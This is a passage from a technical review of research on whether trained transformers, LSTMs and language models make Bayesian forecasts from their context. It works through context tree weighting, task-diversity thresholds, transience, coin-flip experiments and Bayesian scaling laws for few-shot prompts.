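The experiments have the same limitation. On a related task with independent noise, a state-space model came close to the Bayesian error, while a transformer's error levelled off above it. That transformer had one layer of linear attention and no information about position. In a second experiment, on artificial text with 50 hidden topics, the transformer received positions but had only one attention layer, and an induction head requires two. Its accuracy rose and then fell as the context grew, while Mamba's remained high. Zhang and Xing also describe the set-up of an experiment on correlated noise, with contexts of 8 to 512 observations,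 but report no results from it.

The comparison does show that a network's circuits can keep it from reaching the optimum. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general limit. If each of D attention layers can attend only to the latest L tokens, information from at most 1 + D(L − 1) tokens can reach a prediction. With four layers and a window of 100 tokens, that is 397 tokens. However well the network is trained, its error in estimating the source cannot be lower than that of a Bayesian predictor given the same 397 tokens. The circuit determines what information is available, and the Bayesian calculation gives the lowest error achievable with it.

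### Attention as a Bayesian average

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, asks when a single attention head performs Bayesian inference. The hypotheses here are positions in the context, and a head has to infer which position holds the information it needs. Assume that the query q is a random point scattered around the key k of the right position, following a bell curve with variance σ² in each direction. The log-likelihood of that position is then

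q·k/σ² − |k|²/(2σ²) + a constant.

Attention uses only the first term. The second term cancels if the prior gives positions with longer keys exactly enough extra weight. If σ² also equals the square root of the key's dimension, the posterior probabilities equal the standard attention weights. If, in addition, each value is the average information that its position supplies, the head's output is the posterior mean.

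Chedid chooses the prior to fit the keys, so the derivation works for any finite set of them. No trained head could therefore contradict it, and it is again open to the objection that it is empty. Its assumptions would be informative only if researchers tested them separately, for example by checking whether queries scatter around keys as the derivation assumes.

Chedid also shows why a model with a Bayesian head need not be Bayesian as a whole. A transformer averages the values and then passes the result through later layers, whereas a Bayesian mixture makes a separate forecast for each hypothesis and then averages the forecasts. Suppose two values, −1 and 1, are equally likely and a later layer squares its input. Averaging before squaring gives 0, while squaring before averaging gives 1. The posterior mean may also discard information needed for the next-token forecast. The whole model's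 forecasts therefore still have to be tested, even if one component is shown to be Bayesian.

### Which training data produce in-context learning

The remaining argument concerns training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of labelled images. The networks learned to use the context when images of the same class appeared in bursts and there were many rare classes. With a few common classes, they tended to memorise the labels in their weights instead.

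The mixture account explains part of this. If the labels never change, a network that has memorised them gains nothing from the context, just as a predictor that knows a coin's bias gains nothing from earlier flips. But the account does not predict how long memorisation takes, so it does not explain why rare classes matter. Each rare class appears so seldom in training that using the context improves the network's predictions long before it has memorised the labels.

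*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models fine-tuned with examples in their contexts. When the examples were random, the models soon stopped learning from them. When the examples resembled the question, the models learned less of the task in their weights and were more likely to copy labels from the context. The first result fits the Bayesian account, since an ideal predictor would also ignore unhelpful examples. The copying looks more like a shortcut that happened to work on the training data.

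### Why in-context learning can fade

In-context learning can also disappear after it has appeared, which researchers call transience. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that, with further training, networks gradually stopped using the context and relied on memorised labels, even as their training loss continued to fall. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) explains that transience occurs when a network can solve the task either from the context or from memory. That paper's main experiments used about 410 million training contexts, each with its own rule for assigning labels. These were far too many rules to memorise, so studying transience required making memorisation possible.

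A theory of the optimum is compatible with how this process ends. If training uses a fixed list of tasks, the network with the lowest training loss predicts with a mixture over just those tasks, and it need not predict well on new ones. The theory does not explain why the network would first pass through a stage in which it predicts well on new tasks.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes an answer. It treats the memorising solution as a sum of simple and complicated parts, and shows that the simple parts alone come close to the solution that works on new tasks. For example, a network trained on 1,000 particular slopes might first learn their average and spread, which are much the same for any large sample of slopes, and only later their exact values. A network that learns the simple parts first therefore generalises for a while and then memorises. On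 this account, transience is a case of underfitting, meaning that the network works on new tasks because it has not yet fully fitted its training data. The approximation is imperfect, so even a network stopped at the best moment will typically fall short of the fully general solution.

This complicates the defence that Genewein and colleagues offer, which is that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss. If the training tasks are a fixed list, the behaviour that users want appears before the network reaches the minimum, and getting closer destroys it. *Learning Source Structure* accepts a related limit. When the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, there is no single Bayesian predictor for the network to imitate, and Feder and Urbanke expect the match to break down. (A separate Bayesian account of changes during training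 treats the network as weighing a memorising predictor against a generalising one.)

Other researchers have begun to develop theories of training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculate a posterior over the attention weights of a one-layer network, given its training data. They use it to study how a network learns the copying step in the first layer of an induction head. With ordinary attention, the step appears suddenly once there are enough data, whereas with linear attention it begins more gently and then develops smoothly. They confirmed the transition with a standard optimisation algorithm. Their theory is Bayesian in a different sense from the mixture account, because the posterior is over the network's weights.

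Feder and Urbanke suggest a way to connect the two. They treat a network with random initial weights as a prior over predictors, so the number of training sequences it needs depends on how unlikely the right Bayesian predictor is under that prior. Training finds this predictor, which then uses the context to identify the source. This would give the sceptics a theory of the learning as well as of its result, but Feder and Urbanke measure how much training is needed from the errors of trained networks and do not predict it from the architecture.

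## Do small trained models match the exact Bayesian predictor?

Researchers can compute the exact Bayesian mixture for some simple sources. They can then train a network on sequences from these sources and compare its predictions with the mixture's at each symbol. The two sets of predictions are often very close. Harder sources require larger networks and more training, and transformers can fail badly on sequences longer than those they trained on.

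Most of these comparisons use average log loss. On sequences from the training distribution, the gap in loss between a network and the mixture is the average KL divergence between their forecasts. If the gap at some position is g nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the two forecasts differ on the probability of any event by at most √(g/2) on average. A gap of 0.01 nats therefore allows an average difference of up to about 0.07.

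### Coins and dice

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared small LSTMs with exact predictors on ten prediction tasks. The networks had layers 32 units wide and trained on sequences of 20 observations. In one task, each symbol is the roll of a three-sided die with unknown probabilities. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely at the start, the exact forecast for a side that has come up c times in n rolls is (c + 1)/(n + 3). Other tasks used coin flips and draws from normal and exponential distributions.

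For each task, the team trained ten networks and summed the KL divergences between the exact forecasts and the networks' forecasts over the 20 steps. They describe the two sets of forecasts as virtually indistinguishable. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but ended with nearly the same forecasts, as the argument from Gibbs' inequality implies.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with the information the exact predictor uses, such as the counts of heads and tails for a coin. Sequences of up to 20 flips have only 231 possible pairs of counts, although there are more than a million sequences of 20 flips. The team trained one small network to translate the exact predictor's states into the LSTM's memory states, and another to translate in the opposite direction. Forecasts computed from the translated states were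 similar to the original forecasts, which suggests that the LSTM and the exact predictor do similar computations.

Similar states alone are weaker evidence, because the states of untrained LSTMs often matched about as well. The team suspects that even a random recurrent network preserves enough of its input for a translator to recover the counts. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that agents trained in this way to choose actions had states that differed from the minimal ones, even though their behaviour converged to the optimum. This fits Ortega and colleagues' earlier finding that training with log loss does not force a network to store only the counts.

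### Sources that switch without warning

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* used a harder source, a coin whose bias changes at unannounced points. An ideal predictor has to consider every way the changes could have divided the flips into segments, and for 256 flips there are 2²⁵⁵ ways.

Efficient algorithms such as partition tree weighting (PTW) compute the exact mixture for some priors over these divisions. PTW's prior puts a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half, then applies the same rule to each resulting half, and so on. Within a segment, PTW uses the KT estimator, which gives a 1 the probability (c + ½)/(n + 1) after c ones in n symbols. This is the exact Bayesian forecast under a prior that favours biases near 0 and 1.

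A single KT estimator gives the sequence 00001111 a probability of 0.0011. If a new estimator starts at the midpoint, each half has a probability of 0.273 and the whole sequence has a probability of 0.075, which is 70 times higher. The evidence therefore strongly favours a change at the midpoint.

The team trained LSTMs, transformers and simpler recurrent networks on switching sources. On 10,000 test sequences of 256 symbols drawn from PTW's prior, an LSTM had the same mean regret as PTW. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports differences in total regret of about a hundredth of a nat. For comparison, a predictor that always gave both symbols equal probability would have a total log loss of 177 nats on such a sequence.

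The networks also learned the particular prior in their training data. Another exact algorithm, LIN, averages over all possible divisions using a different prior. Networks trained on PTW's sequences were optimal on those sequences but not on LIN's, like PTW itself.

How quickly a model recovers after a change also depends on its training data. The LSTM trained on switching sources adapted rapidly after each change. The transformers that Feder and Urbanke trained on sources that never change recovered only as fast as a Bayesian predictor that assumes no change can happen.

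### How context tree weighting works

In the switching sources, the next symbol depends on when it occurs but not on the symbols just before it. In a variable-order Markov source, the latest symbols determine which of several coins produces the next one. For example, the source might use one coin after every 0, another after 01, and another after 11. We can draw this rule as a tree that branches on the latest symbol, then on the one before it, and so on, with a coin at the end of each branch.

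Context tree weighting (CTW) computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all such trees up to a fixed depth and all biases of their coins. In its prior, each branch either stops or splits in two, with equal probability, until it reaches the maximum depth. The example tree requires two splits and three stops, so its prior weight is 1/32 if the maximum depth is greater than two. By the mixture bound, not knowing the tree therefore adds at most five bits to the total log loss. Not knowing the biases adds roughly ½ log₂ n bits for each coin, where n is the number of times the source has used that coin.

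Even with a maximum depth of five there are 458,330 trees, so listing them quickly becomes impossible. CTW avoids this by working with contexts instead of whole trees. For each context s it calculates

P(s) = ½ KT(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s).

KT(s) is the probability that a single KT estimator assigns to all the symbols that have followed s. The contexts 0s and 1s extend s one symbol further back, so if s is 1, they are 01 and 11. The formula gives equal prior weight to stopping at s and to splitting. At the maximum depth no split is possible, so P(s) equals KT(s). P of the empty context is the mixture's probability for the entire sequence.

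The formula covers every tree because multiplying P(0s) by P(1s) combines every subtree on one side with every subtree on the other. After a new symbol, CTW updates only the contexts that match the end of the sequence so far, one at each depth. The work per symbol therefore grows with the depth of the tree, not with the number of trees.

Suppose the maximum depth is one, the sequence is 10101010, and a 0 came before it. A single estimator again gives the sequence a probability of 0.0011. Splitting on the previous symbol separates the four 1s, which all follow a 0, from the four 0s, which all follow a 1. Each group has a probability of 0.273, so the split tree gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.075 and has a posterior weight of 70/71. After the final 0, the split tree forecasts a 1 with probability 0.9 and the single estimator with probability 0.5. CTW's forecast is their weighted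 average, 0.89.

### Networks trained on Markov sources

Grau-Moya and colleagues used CTW as the benchmark for networks trained on variable-order sources. The largest transformer had six layers and the largest LSTM three, and each trained on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. On 6,000 new sequences from trees up to 24 levels deep, the transformer matched CTW's total regret, and the LSTM matched it or came close. On a sample sequence, the transformer's forecasts almost completely overlapped with CTW's. The team plots the regrets as curves but does not give a numerical gap.

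The test is easier than the maximum depth suggests, because under CTW's prior half of all trees consist of a single coin and about 70 per cent have a depth of two or less. Good average performance could therefore hide poor forecasts on deep trees. The team found similar performance at all tree depths, but the networks performed worse on contexts of medium length. Contexts of 11 or more symbols were too rare for reliable measurement.

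*Learning Source Structure* reports that Zhou, Tian and Diggavi constructed a transformer that implements CTW exactly, so the architecture is not an obstacle. They also found that trained transformers with two or more layers could learn the task. The construction itself does not show that training finds suitable weights.

In a variable-order source, each coin has its own independent bias, so the symbols that follow 01 don't help estimate the bias of the coin used after 11. Feder and Urbanke made the problem harder with sources where the symbols that follow one context help predict those that follow another. In the hardest case, each label stood for a pair of numbers that followed independent chains, as in their shuffled-label test, but there were only 16 labels and the table linking labels to pairs changed with every sequence.

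The exact predictor sums over all 259,459,200 essentially different tables. By the mixture bound, not knowing the table adds at most 28 bits to its total loss. No network of this size could calculate a separate forecast for each table, so the transformers must have used some shortcut. The larger transformer was also wider than the smaller one. Their gaps after 1,024 tokens were as follows.

| Transformer | Training sequences | Gap to the exact predictor (bits per token) |
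|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.105 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.091 |
| Eight layers | 12.8 million | 0.0057 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.0024 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the labels as one ordinary Markov chain has a gap of about 0.086 bits. The two-layer network did slightly worse, even with four times as much training, so it gained little or nothing from the hidden structure. The eight-layer network clearly used that structure, and doubling its training more than halved the gap.

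Feder and Urbanke summarise the gaps of their largest models as below 0.01 bits per token, but on the hidden-table source the gap after 256 tokens was between 0.022 and 0.025 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, this allows an average difference of up to about 0.09 in the probability of an event, compared with 0.03 after 1,024 tokens. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the Bayesian forecast is hardest to imitate here because the posterior has excluded many tables but is still spread over several. A network also has to learn the most from its context at these middle positions, so comparing only at the end of a long sequence makes the match look better than it is.

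### Two priors for the same training data

Feder and Urbanke measured how much the prior a network learns affects its loss. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1, then tested both on the first network's two coins. Over 256 flips, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For the exact Bayesian predictors with these two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

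The right prior is less obvious when training uses a finite list of tasks drawn from a wider family. Suppose a model must fit a line y = wx from noisy examples, and the training list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, drawn from a bell curve. A *memorising predictor* is the Bayesian mixture over the listed slopes. A *generalising predictor* is the mixture over the entire bell curve, which gives the same forecast as ridge regression. If a prompt comes from a line with slope 3, the memorising predictor soon identifies the slope and has the lower loss. If the true slope is 2.2, the memorising predictor converges to 3, the nearer listed slope, as examples accumulate, while the generalising predictor converges to 2.2.

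The memorising predictor has the lowest training loss, by Gibbs' inequality, but transformers do not always learn it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on lists of linear regression tasks and found a threshold of task diversity. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, while those trained beyond the threshold behaved like the generalising one and so did well on tasks outside the list. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because it differs from the Bayesian predictor for the training list.

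Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) studied regression with several families of functions. As *Learning Source Structure* reports, sufficiently capable transformers followed the exact Bayesian predictors on single families and on mixtures of them, but departed from the Bayesian rule outside their training families.

### Fit against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain the threshold by treating pretraining as a choice between the two predictors. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn, linear regression, and classifying items into two groups. For each kind, they varied the number of tasks in the training list, D, and the number of training steps, N.

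Their formula predicts a network's output as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors' outputs. If p is the weight of the memorising predictor, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2.

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on training tasks. K_M and K_G are the estimated complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the team obtained by compressing the code and data each one needs. A longer list of tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the outputs of trained networks.

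At the start of training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. The loss term grows with training and eventually favours the memorising one, which accounts for transience. With a long list, the complexity term is so large that this switch may not happen before training ends, which would look like a diversity threshold.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants on some combinations of N and D and tested the formula on others. They repeated this for 72 maps, covering networks of different widths, context lengths and task dimensions. For regression, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in outputs. Its average agreement with the networks was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns.

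These scores are impressive for a formula that uses no information about the network's internals, but they are partly due to the similarity of the two predictors. Where the two predictors give nearly the same forecast, any weighting of them predicts the network's output well. A better check is to measure each network's relative distance from the two predictors and compare it with the weight p. The correlations were 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings, although the team had not fitted the formula to these distances.

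The formula also predicts when a network should switch to memorising. The two predictors have equal weight when the loss and complexity terms are equal, which gives

N = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2 / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is one half, doubling the fraction in brackets makes the switch take four times as long. The team found that the time to the switch grew faster than linearly with D, as predicted, though the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve.

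The formula conflicts with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the diversity threshold, further training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising predictor. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even above the threshold. On their account, the threshold depends on how long training lasts and on the size of the network, since wider networks memorised more. The drift might effectively never finish if the list of training tasks is so long that the memorising and generalising predictors are almost the same.

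Whether the generalising predictor counts as Bayesian depends on the prior. The predictor applies Bayes' rule to the wider family, and Wurgaft and colleagues argue that choosing it can also be optimal for a learner whose prior favours simple predictors. They fitted the strength of this preference to the networks' outputs, so they chose the prior partly after seeing the results. But the formula's three constants could not be adjusted separately for each training run, and the formula also did well on runs outside the fit, so the results could have contradicted their account.

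The quantitative tests used sequences from training tasks, and the team acknowledges that it still has to extend the analysis to new tasks. Those matter most because memorising and generalising predictors differ most on them. The three settings also suit an account with only two candidate predictors. Other researchers needed four to describe how transformers behaved on Markov chains.

### Sequences longer than those in training

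CTW works on sequences of any length, since a longer sequence only adds to its counts. To test whether the networks do too, Grau-Moya and colleagues ran those trained on 256 symbols on sequences of 1,024. All of them did fairly well up to position 256. After that, transformers of every size deteriorated very rapidly, and their predictions were often ten times worse than those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best on the longer sequences. The pattern was the same for networks trained on the output of random programs and on algorithmic tasks.

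According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, the likely cause is how these transformers represent position. Each position has its own numerical code, and training did not include the codes for positions 257 to 1,024. An LSTM has no such codes because it applies the same update at every step. For instance, Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on 20 steps, and the networks still followed the exact predictor for up to 30.

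This failure is evidence against the idea that the transformers had learned CTW as a general procedure, though it does not contradict the theorem. They had learned to produce CTW's forecasts at positions 1 to 256. They might contain the right counting procedure and fail only because unfamiliar position codes disrupt it. Comparing outputs within the training length could not have distinguished these possibilities.

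### From synthetic sources to language models

For small problems, the experiments support the mixture account's assumptions that a network can represent the Bayesian predictor and that training can find it. Ordinary transformers and LSTMs, trained only to predict the next symbol, learned priors over coins, switching points and Markov chains with small errors. It is therefore reasonable to expect language models to make roughly Bayesian forecasts on the parts of their training data that are common and simple enough.

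How much of language this covers is less clear. The eight-layer network needed over 26 billion tokens to come close to the exact predictor on the hidden-table source, which has only 16 labels and a short mathematical description. DeepSeek was trained on 32 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times as many, but web text surely contains more than 1,200 regularities that are as hard to learn. The comparison is crude, since language models are far larger than the test networks and can reuse what they learn about one regularity for another. Still, it gives no reason to assume that language models come as close to the exact predictor on web text as the small networks do on coins.

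The synthetic training data also included a practically unlimited supply of new sources from a fixed family. Web text is a finite collection in which some sources are repeated thousands of times and others appear once. The work on task diversity suggests that a language model may therefore be close to a memorising predictor on common material and to a generalising one elsewhere. Anyone testing whether the model's forecasts are Bayesian would have to specify which predictor's prior they are using.

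An exact comparison is impossible for language models, so Feder and Urbanke propose tests based on what their small networks did. For example, a language model should keep having extra loss on text whose structure differs from its training data, however long the prompt is. If its training data rarely change subject without warning, it should also adapt slowly to such a change. They did not run these tests.

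## Do language models' errors fall with context as the theory predicts?

Pretrained language models make smaller errors as they read more, both on ordinary text and on simple artificial sources. The theory also predicts how quickly the errors should fall, but few experiments test this. In most that do, the models either learn more slowly than an exact Bayesian mixture or settle on forecasts that are somewhat wrong. Other experiments show only that a model predicts well after reading some context, which is weaker evidence because a predictor can do that without updating as a mixture does.

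### Why ordinary text cannot test the bound

The mixture bound limits regret, which is the difference between two losses, and on ordinary text researchers can measure only one of them. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* divides a model's expected loss on a source into three parts:

total loss = entropy of the source + regret of the ideal mixture + extra loss of the model over the mixture.

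The entropy is the loss that no predictor can avoid, even if it knows the source. A coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits per flip, so a model that loses 0.75 bits has an excess of 0.03. Nobody knows the entropy of a news article. If a model loses 3 bits on a typical token at position 1,000, the excess might be 0.1 bits or a whole bit. (The review writes the last part as a KL divergence, the approximation gap. This is right on average over the sources in the mixture, but on a single source the model can beat the mixture, which makes this part negative.)

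Comparing two positions doesn't solve the problem, because the unavoidable loss changes with position too. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the conditional entropy of text falls as a power of the context length, towards a floor. Learning about a source can also produce a power law, so we can't tell from the shape of the measured loss which of the two is causing it to fall.

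Fitting a curve to estimate the floor doesn't help much either. Suppose the loss at position n is 2 + 4n^(−0.2) bits. The curve 1 + 4.11n^(−0.1) stays within 0.06 bits of it from position 100 to position 10,000, yet has half the floor and half the exponent. The theory predicts the exponent, so a small error in the measured loss can invalidate the test.

One could instead compare the model with a specialist, such as a predictor trained only on recipes. This comparison can be made without knowing the entropy, but it requires the specialist's prior weight, which nobody can measure directly from a collection of web text.

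### Loss by position

The power law that Kaplan and colleagues found covered contexts of 1,024 tokens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, published in October 2026, reports measurements up to 4,096 tokens. It includes only documents that fill the whole context, so the average loss at every position covers the same documents. If short documents were included, they would drop out at later positions, and the average loss could fall merely because long documents are easier to predict.

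The main charts plot each network's loss relative to that of a standard network of the same size, over ranges of positions that double in width. A lower value means better prediction at those positions, but not necessarily more improvement since the start of the document. A network with a better vocabulary and grammar could have a lower loss everywhere without learning any more from its context. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score comes closer to measuring improvement, but there is still no optimum to compare it with.

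These measurements confirm that loss falls with position in current architectures. Researchers can test whether it falls at the predicted rate only with sources whose statistics they know.

### Repeating patterns

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 models lists of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, such as 011. One prompt asked for random coin flips and gave the list as the start of the answer. Another asked whether the list came from a random process or a non-random algorithm.

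With a short list, the models classified the sequence as random and continued it with random-looking flips. As the list grew, they switched abruptly to classifying it as non-random and repeating the pattern. To score the continuations, the team added up the probabilities of every run of six flips that fitted the pattern. Only 3 of the 64 possible runs fit the pattern 011, one for each starting point. The scores rose along S-shaped curves as the list grew.

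The team takes the abrupt change as evidence of model selection, in which a predictor uses only its most probable hypothesis. In their illustration, a mixture that averages its hypotheses changes gradually. But a mixture can also change abruptly if each symbol provides strong evidence. Suppose the repeating pattern has a prior weight of about one in a million, or 2⁻²⁰, and a fair coin has the rest. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the pattern's odds. The pattern's posterior weight is 3 per cent after 15 such flips, 50 per cent after 20 and 97 per cent after 25. An exact mixture would therefore also produce an S-shaped curve.

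In this example, the mixture's excess loss over the pattern stays close to one bit per flip for most of the first 20 flips, then drops to almost zero. The total excess loss is about 20 bits, which is within the mixture bound. The position of the drop shows how much prior weight the pattern had.

Bigelow and colleagues' definition of randomness could make this a test of the rate. A fair coin gives a sequence of n flips a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and their non-random hypothesis gives it 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. The switch from the random to the non-random hypothesis should come when n exceeds K. But unless the program lengths are fixed in advance, any switching point fits some prior. The experiment therefore supports the predicted shape for a single hidden pattern but doesn't test the rate.

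The team also suggests that smooth loss curves may hide many sudden changes. Suppose a model has an excess loss of one bit per token on each document until it recognises the document's pattern, and none afterwards. If the share of documents it has yet to recognise after n tokens is 1/√n, the average excess loss also falls as 1/√n, even though the excess on each document drops all at once. This is another reason why the average loss by position is weak evidence of what the model is learning.

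### Coin flips

A biased coin has one unknown parameter, so the excess loss of an exact predictor should fall as 1/(2n) nats after n flips. A predictor can deviate from this curve because it starts with a bad prior or because it updates wrongly. The effect of a bad prior shrinks as flips accumulate. For example, a predictor might start as if it had already seen seven heads and three tails, and then predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. After 100 typical flips its forecast is 0.245, and after 1,000 it is 0.205. The total extra loss from the bad prior stays bounded. Wrong updating can add loss on every flip, so the total grows without limit.

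Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate the two. They read the probabilities of heads and tails directly from open models with up to 12 billion weights. Using 50 wordings of a prompt about a coin flip, they found every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt mostly had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Example flips worked better than a description of the bias, with three reducing the error considerably, although some remained even after 100.

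To study how the models update their forecasts, the team used sequences of 100 flips in which the coin landed heads 75 per cent of the time for the first half and 25 per cent for the second. They compared the models' forecasts with those of a filter that keeps running counts of heads and tails. After every flip, the filter multiplies both counts by a discount γ, then adds one to the count of the side that came up. Its forecast for heads is the count of heads divided by the sum of the two counts. With γ = 1, this is exact Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias. A smaller γ gives older flips less weight, and the sum of the counts eventually levels off at about 1/(1 − γ).

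| Model | Best-fitting discount γ | Long-run total of the counts (flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that their errors come mainly from bad priors. The discounts don't fit this conclusion very well. On a coin with a fixed bias, the filter's excess loss would level off at roughly (1 − γ)/(2(1 + γ)) nats per flip. For Llama-3.1-8B this is 0.032 nats, about what an exact predictor reaches after 16 flips. The exact predictor would reach 0.005 nats after 100 flips and keep improving. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's discount is so low that the latest flip has more than twice the weight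 of all earlier flips combined.

However, the coin's bias in this experiment changed halfway through. A Bayesian predictor that expects changes also gives recent flips more weight, and web text is full of changes. The discount may therefore reflect a reasonable prior over changing sources. A single fitted discount can't distinguish this from faulty updating. Longer sequences from a coin with a fixed bias would be more informative, because a predictor that allowed for a fixed bias would gradually stop discounting the early flips.

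The paper also says that instruction-tuned models generally have much lower discounts. This holds for Gemma and Llama, but Mistral's discount rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

Larger models were no better at learning from the flips. In a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference for a coin that landed heads 20 per cent of the time, and the largest model mostly did worse than the smaller ones.

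Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of size in *BayesBench*. They showed seven models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, sequences of 100 flips from coins that landed heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. To test the rate directly, they compared the model's forecast after each flip with (h + 1)/(n + 2), the exact forecast for a uniform prior after h heads in n flips. All the models' forecasts tended to move in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But the smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to one half, while the larger models' forecasts often moved too far, ending up near 0 or 1.

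Overshooting can greatly increase log loss. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.75, it loses an extra 0.32 bits per flip on average, or 32 bits over 100 flips. A Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior would lose only a few extra bits over all 100 flips.

Part of the overshooting may come from the prompt, which asked the model to "Predict the next flip" by choosing heads or tails. If a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the best single answer is always heads, so a model trained to give the best answer might put nearly all its probability on heads even if it had estimated the bias well. Small models also sometimes gave visibly different forecasts depending on whether the flips came one at a time in a conversation or all in one prompt. This gap shrank in larger models, but they were still overconfident.

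In a second task, Samanta and colleagues gave the models up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and asked them to forecast the user's rating of one further film, which was the same in every test. Larger models were better at identifying the user's type, but this didn't reliably improve their forecasts. A mixture's forecast depends on its posterior, so a better posterior should improve the forecast. The exact predictor had more detailed information about each type than the models did. That would explain some gap between its forecasts and theirs, but not why identifying the type better didn't reliably improve the models' forecasts.

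This study dates from July 2026 but uses models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, released in 2024. The method requires access to the probabilities of individual tokens. Gupta and colleagues note that this rules out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so the results may not describe the most capable systems now in use.

### How evidence adds up over many examples

Few-shot prompts allow a similar test if the examples all demonstrate one task. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* uses Bayes' theorem to predict the probability that a model gives to the next correct example after n earlier ones:

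p(n) = (w₁P₁^(Kn+1) + w₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (w₁P₁^(Kn) + w₂P₂^(Kn)).

Here w₁ is the prior weight of the demonstrated task, and P₁ is the probability that a predictor for this task gives each example. The other two numbers describe the alternatives. If w₁ is 0.01, P₁ is 0.9, P₂ is 0.1 and K is 1, the probability rises from 0.11 with no examples to 0.46 after two and 0.89 after four.

The number K stretches or compresses the curve to allow for examples that contain several tokens or differ in how informative they are. It also weakens the test, because Bayes' theorem applied to the stated probabilities requires K to be 1. A model that learned at half the speed the theorem predicts would fit equally well with K set to one half.

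The team compared this formula with two power laws and a logistic curve, first on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset from Xie and colleagues, and then on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights. They gave the larger models reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests, with as many examples as the context could hold. The table gives errors as fractions of the average probability.

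| Curve | GINC, fitted to the whole curve | GINC, predicted from the first 5 per cent | Large models, average fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The middle column is the best evidence for the Bayesian account. The team fitted each curve to the first 5 per cent of the examples and predicted the rest, and the Bayesian formula had the smallest error. Once the early examples have set K, this tests the rate. The fitted prior weights were also roughly equal, as expected for five sources that were equally common in training.

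For the large models, the four curves fitted about equally well, and most differences weren't statistically significant. The team says its results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't show that language models are Bayesian learners.

In the Bayesian formula, the log odds in favour of the demonstrated task grow in proportion to n, the number of examples. In the logistic curve, they grow only in proportion to log n, so the first hundred examples provide twice as much evidence as the first ten, instead of ten times as much. If both curves fit, the data don't show how fast the models accumulate evidence.

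Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a form between these two. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions, with answers that matched a persona such as a narcissist, and measured the probability of an answer in the same spirit. They also used activation steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the network's internal activations to push it towards the persona. Their formula is

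log odds of the persona = b + am + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering and the other letters are fitted constants. The term b represents the prior, which steering shifts by a fixed amount. The last term is the evidence from the examples.

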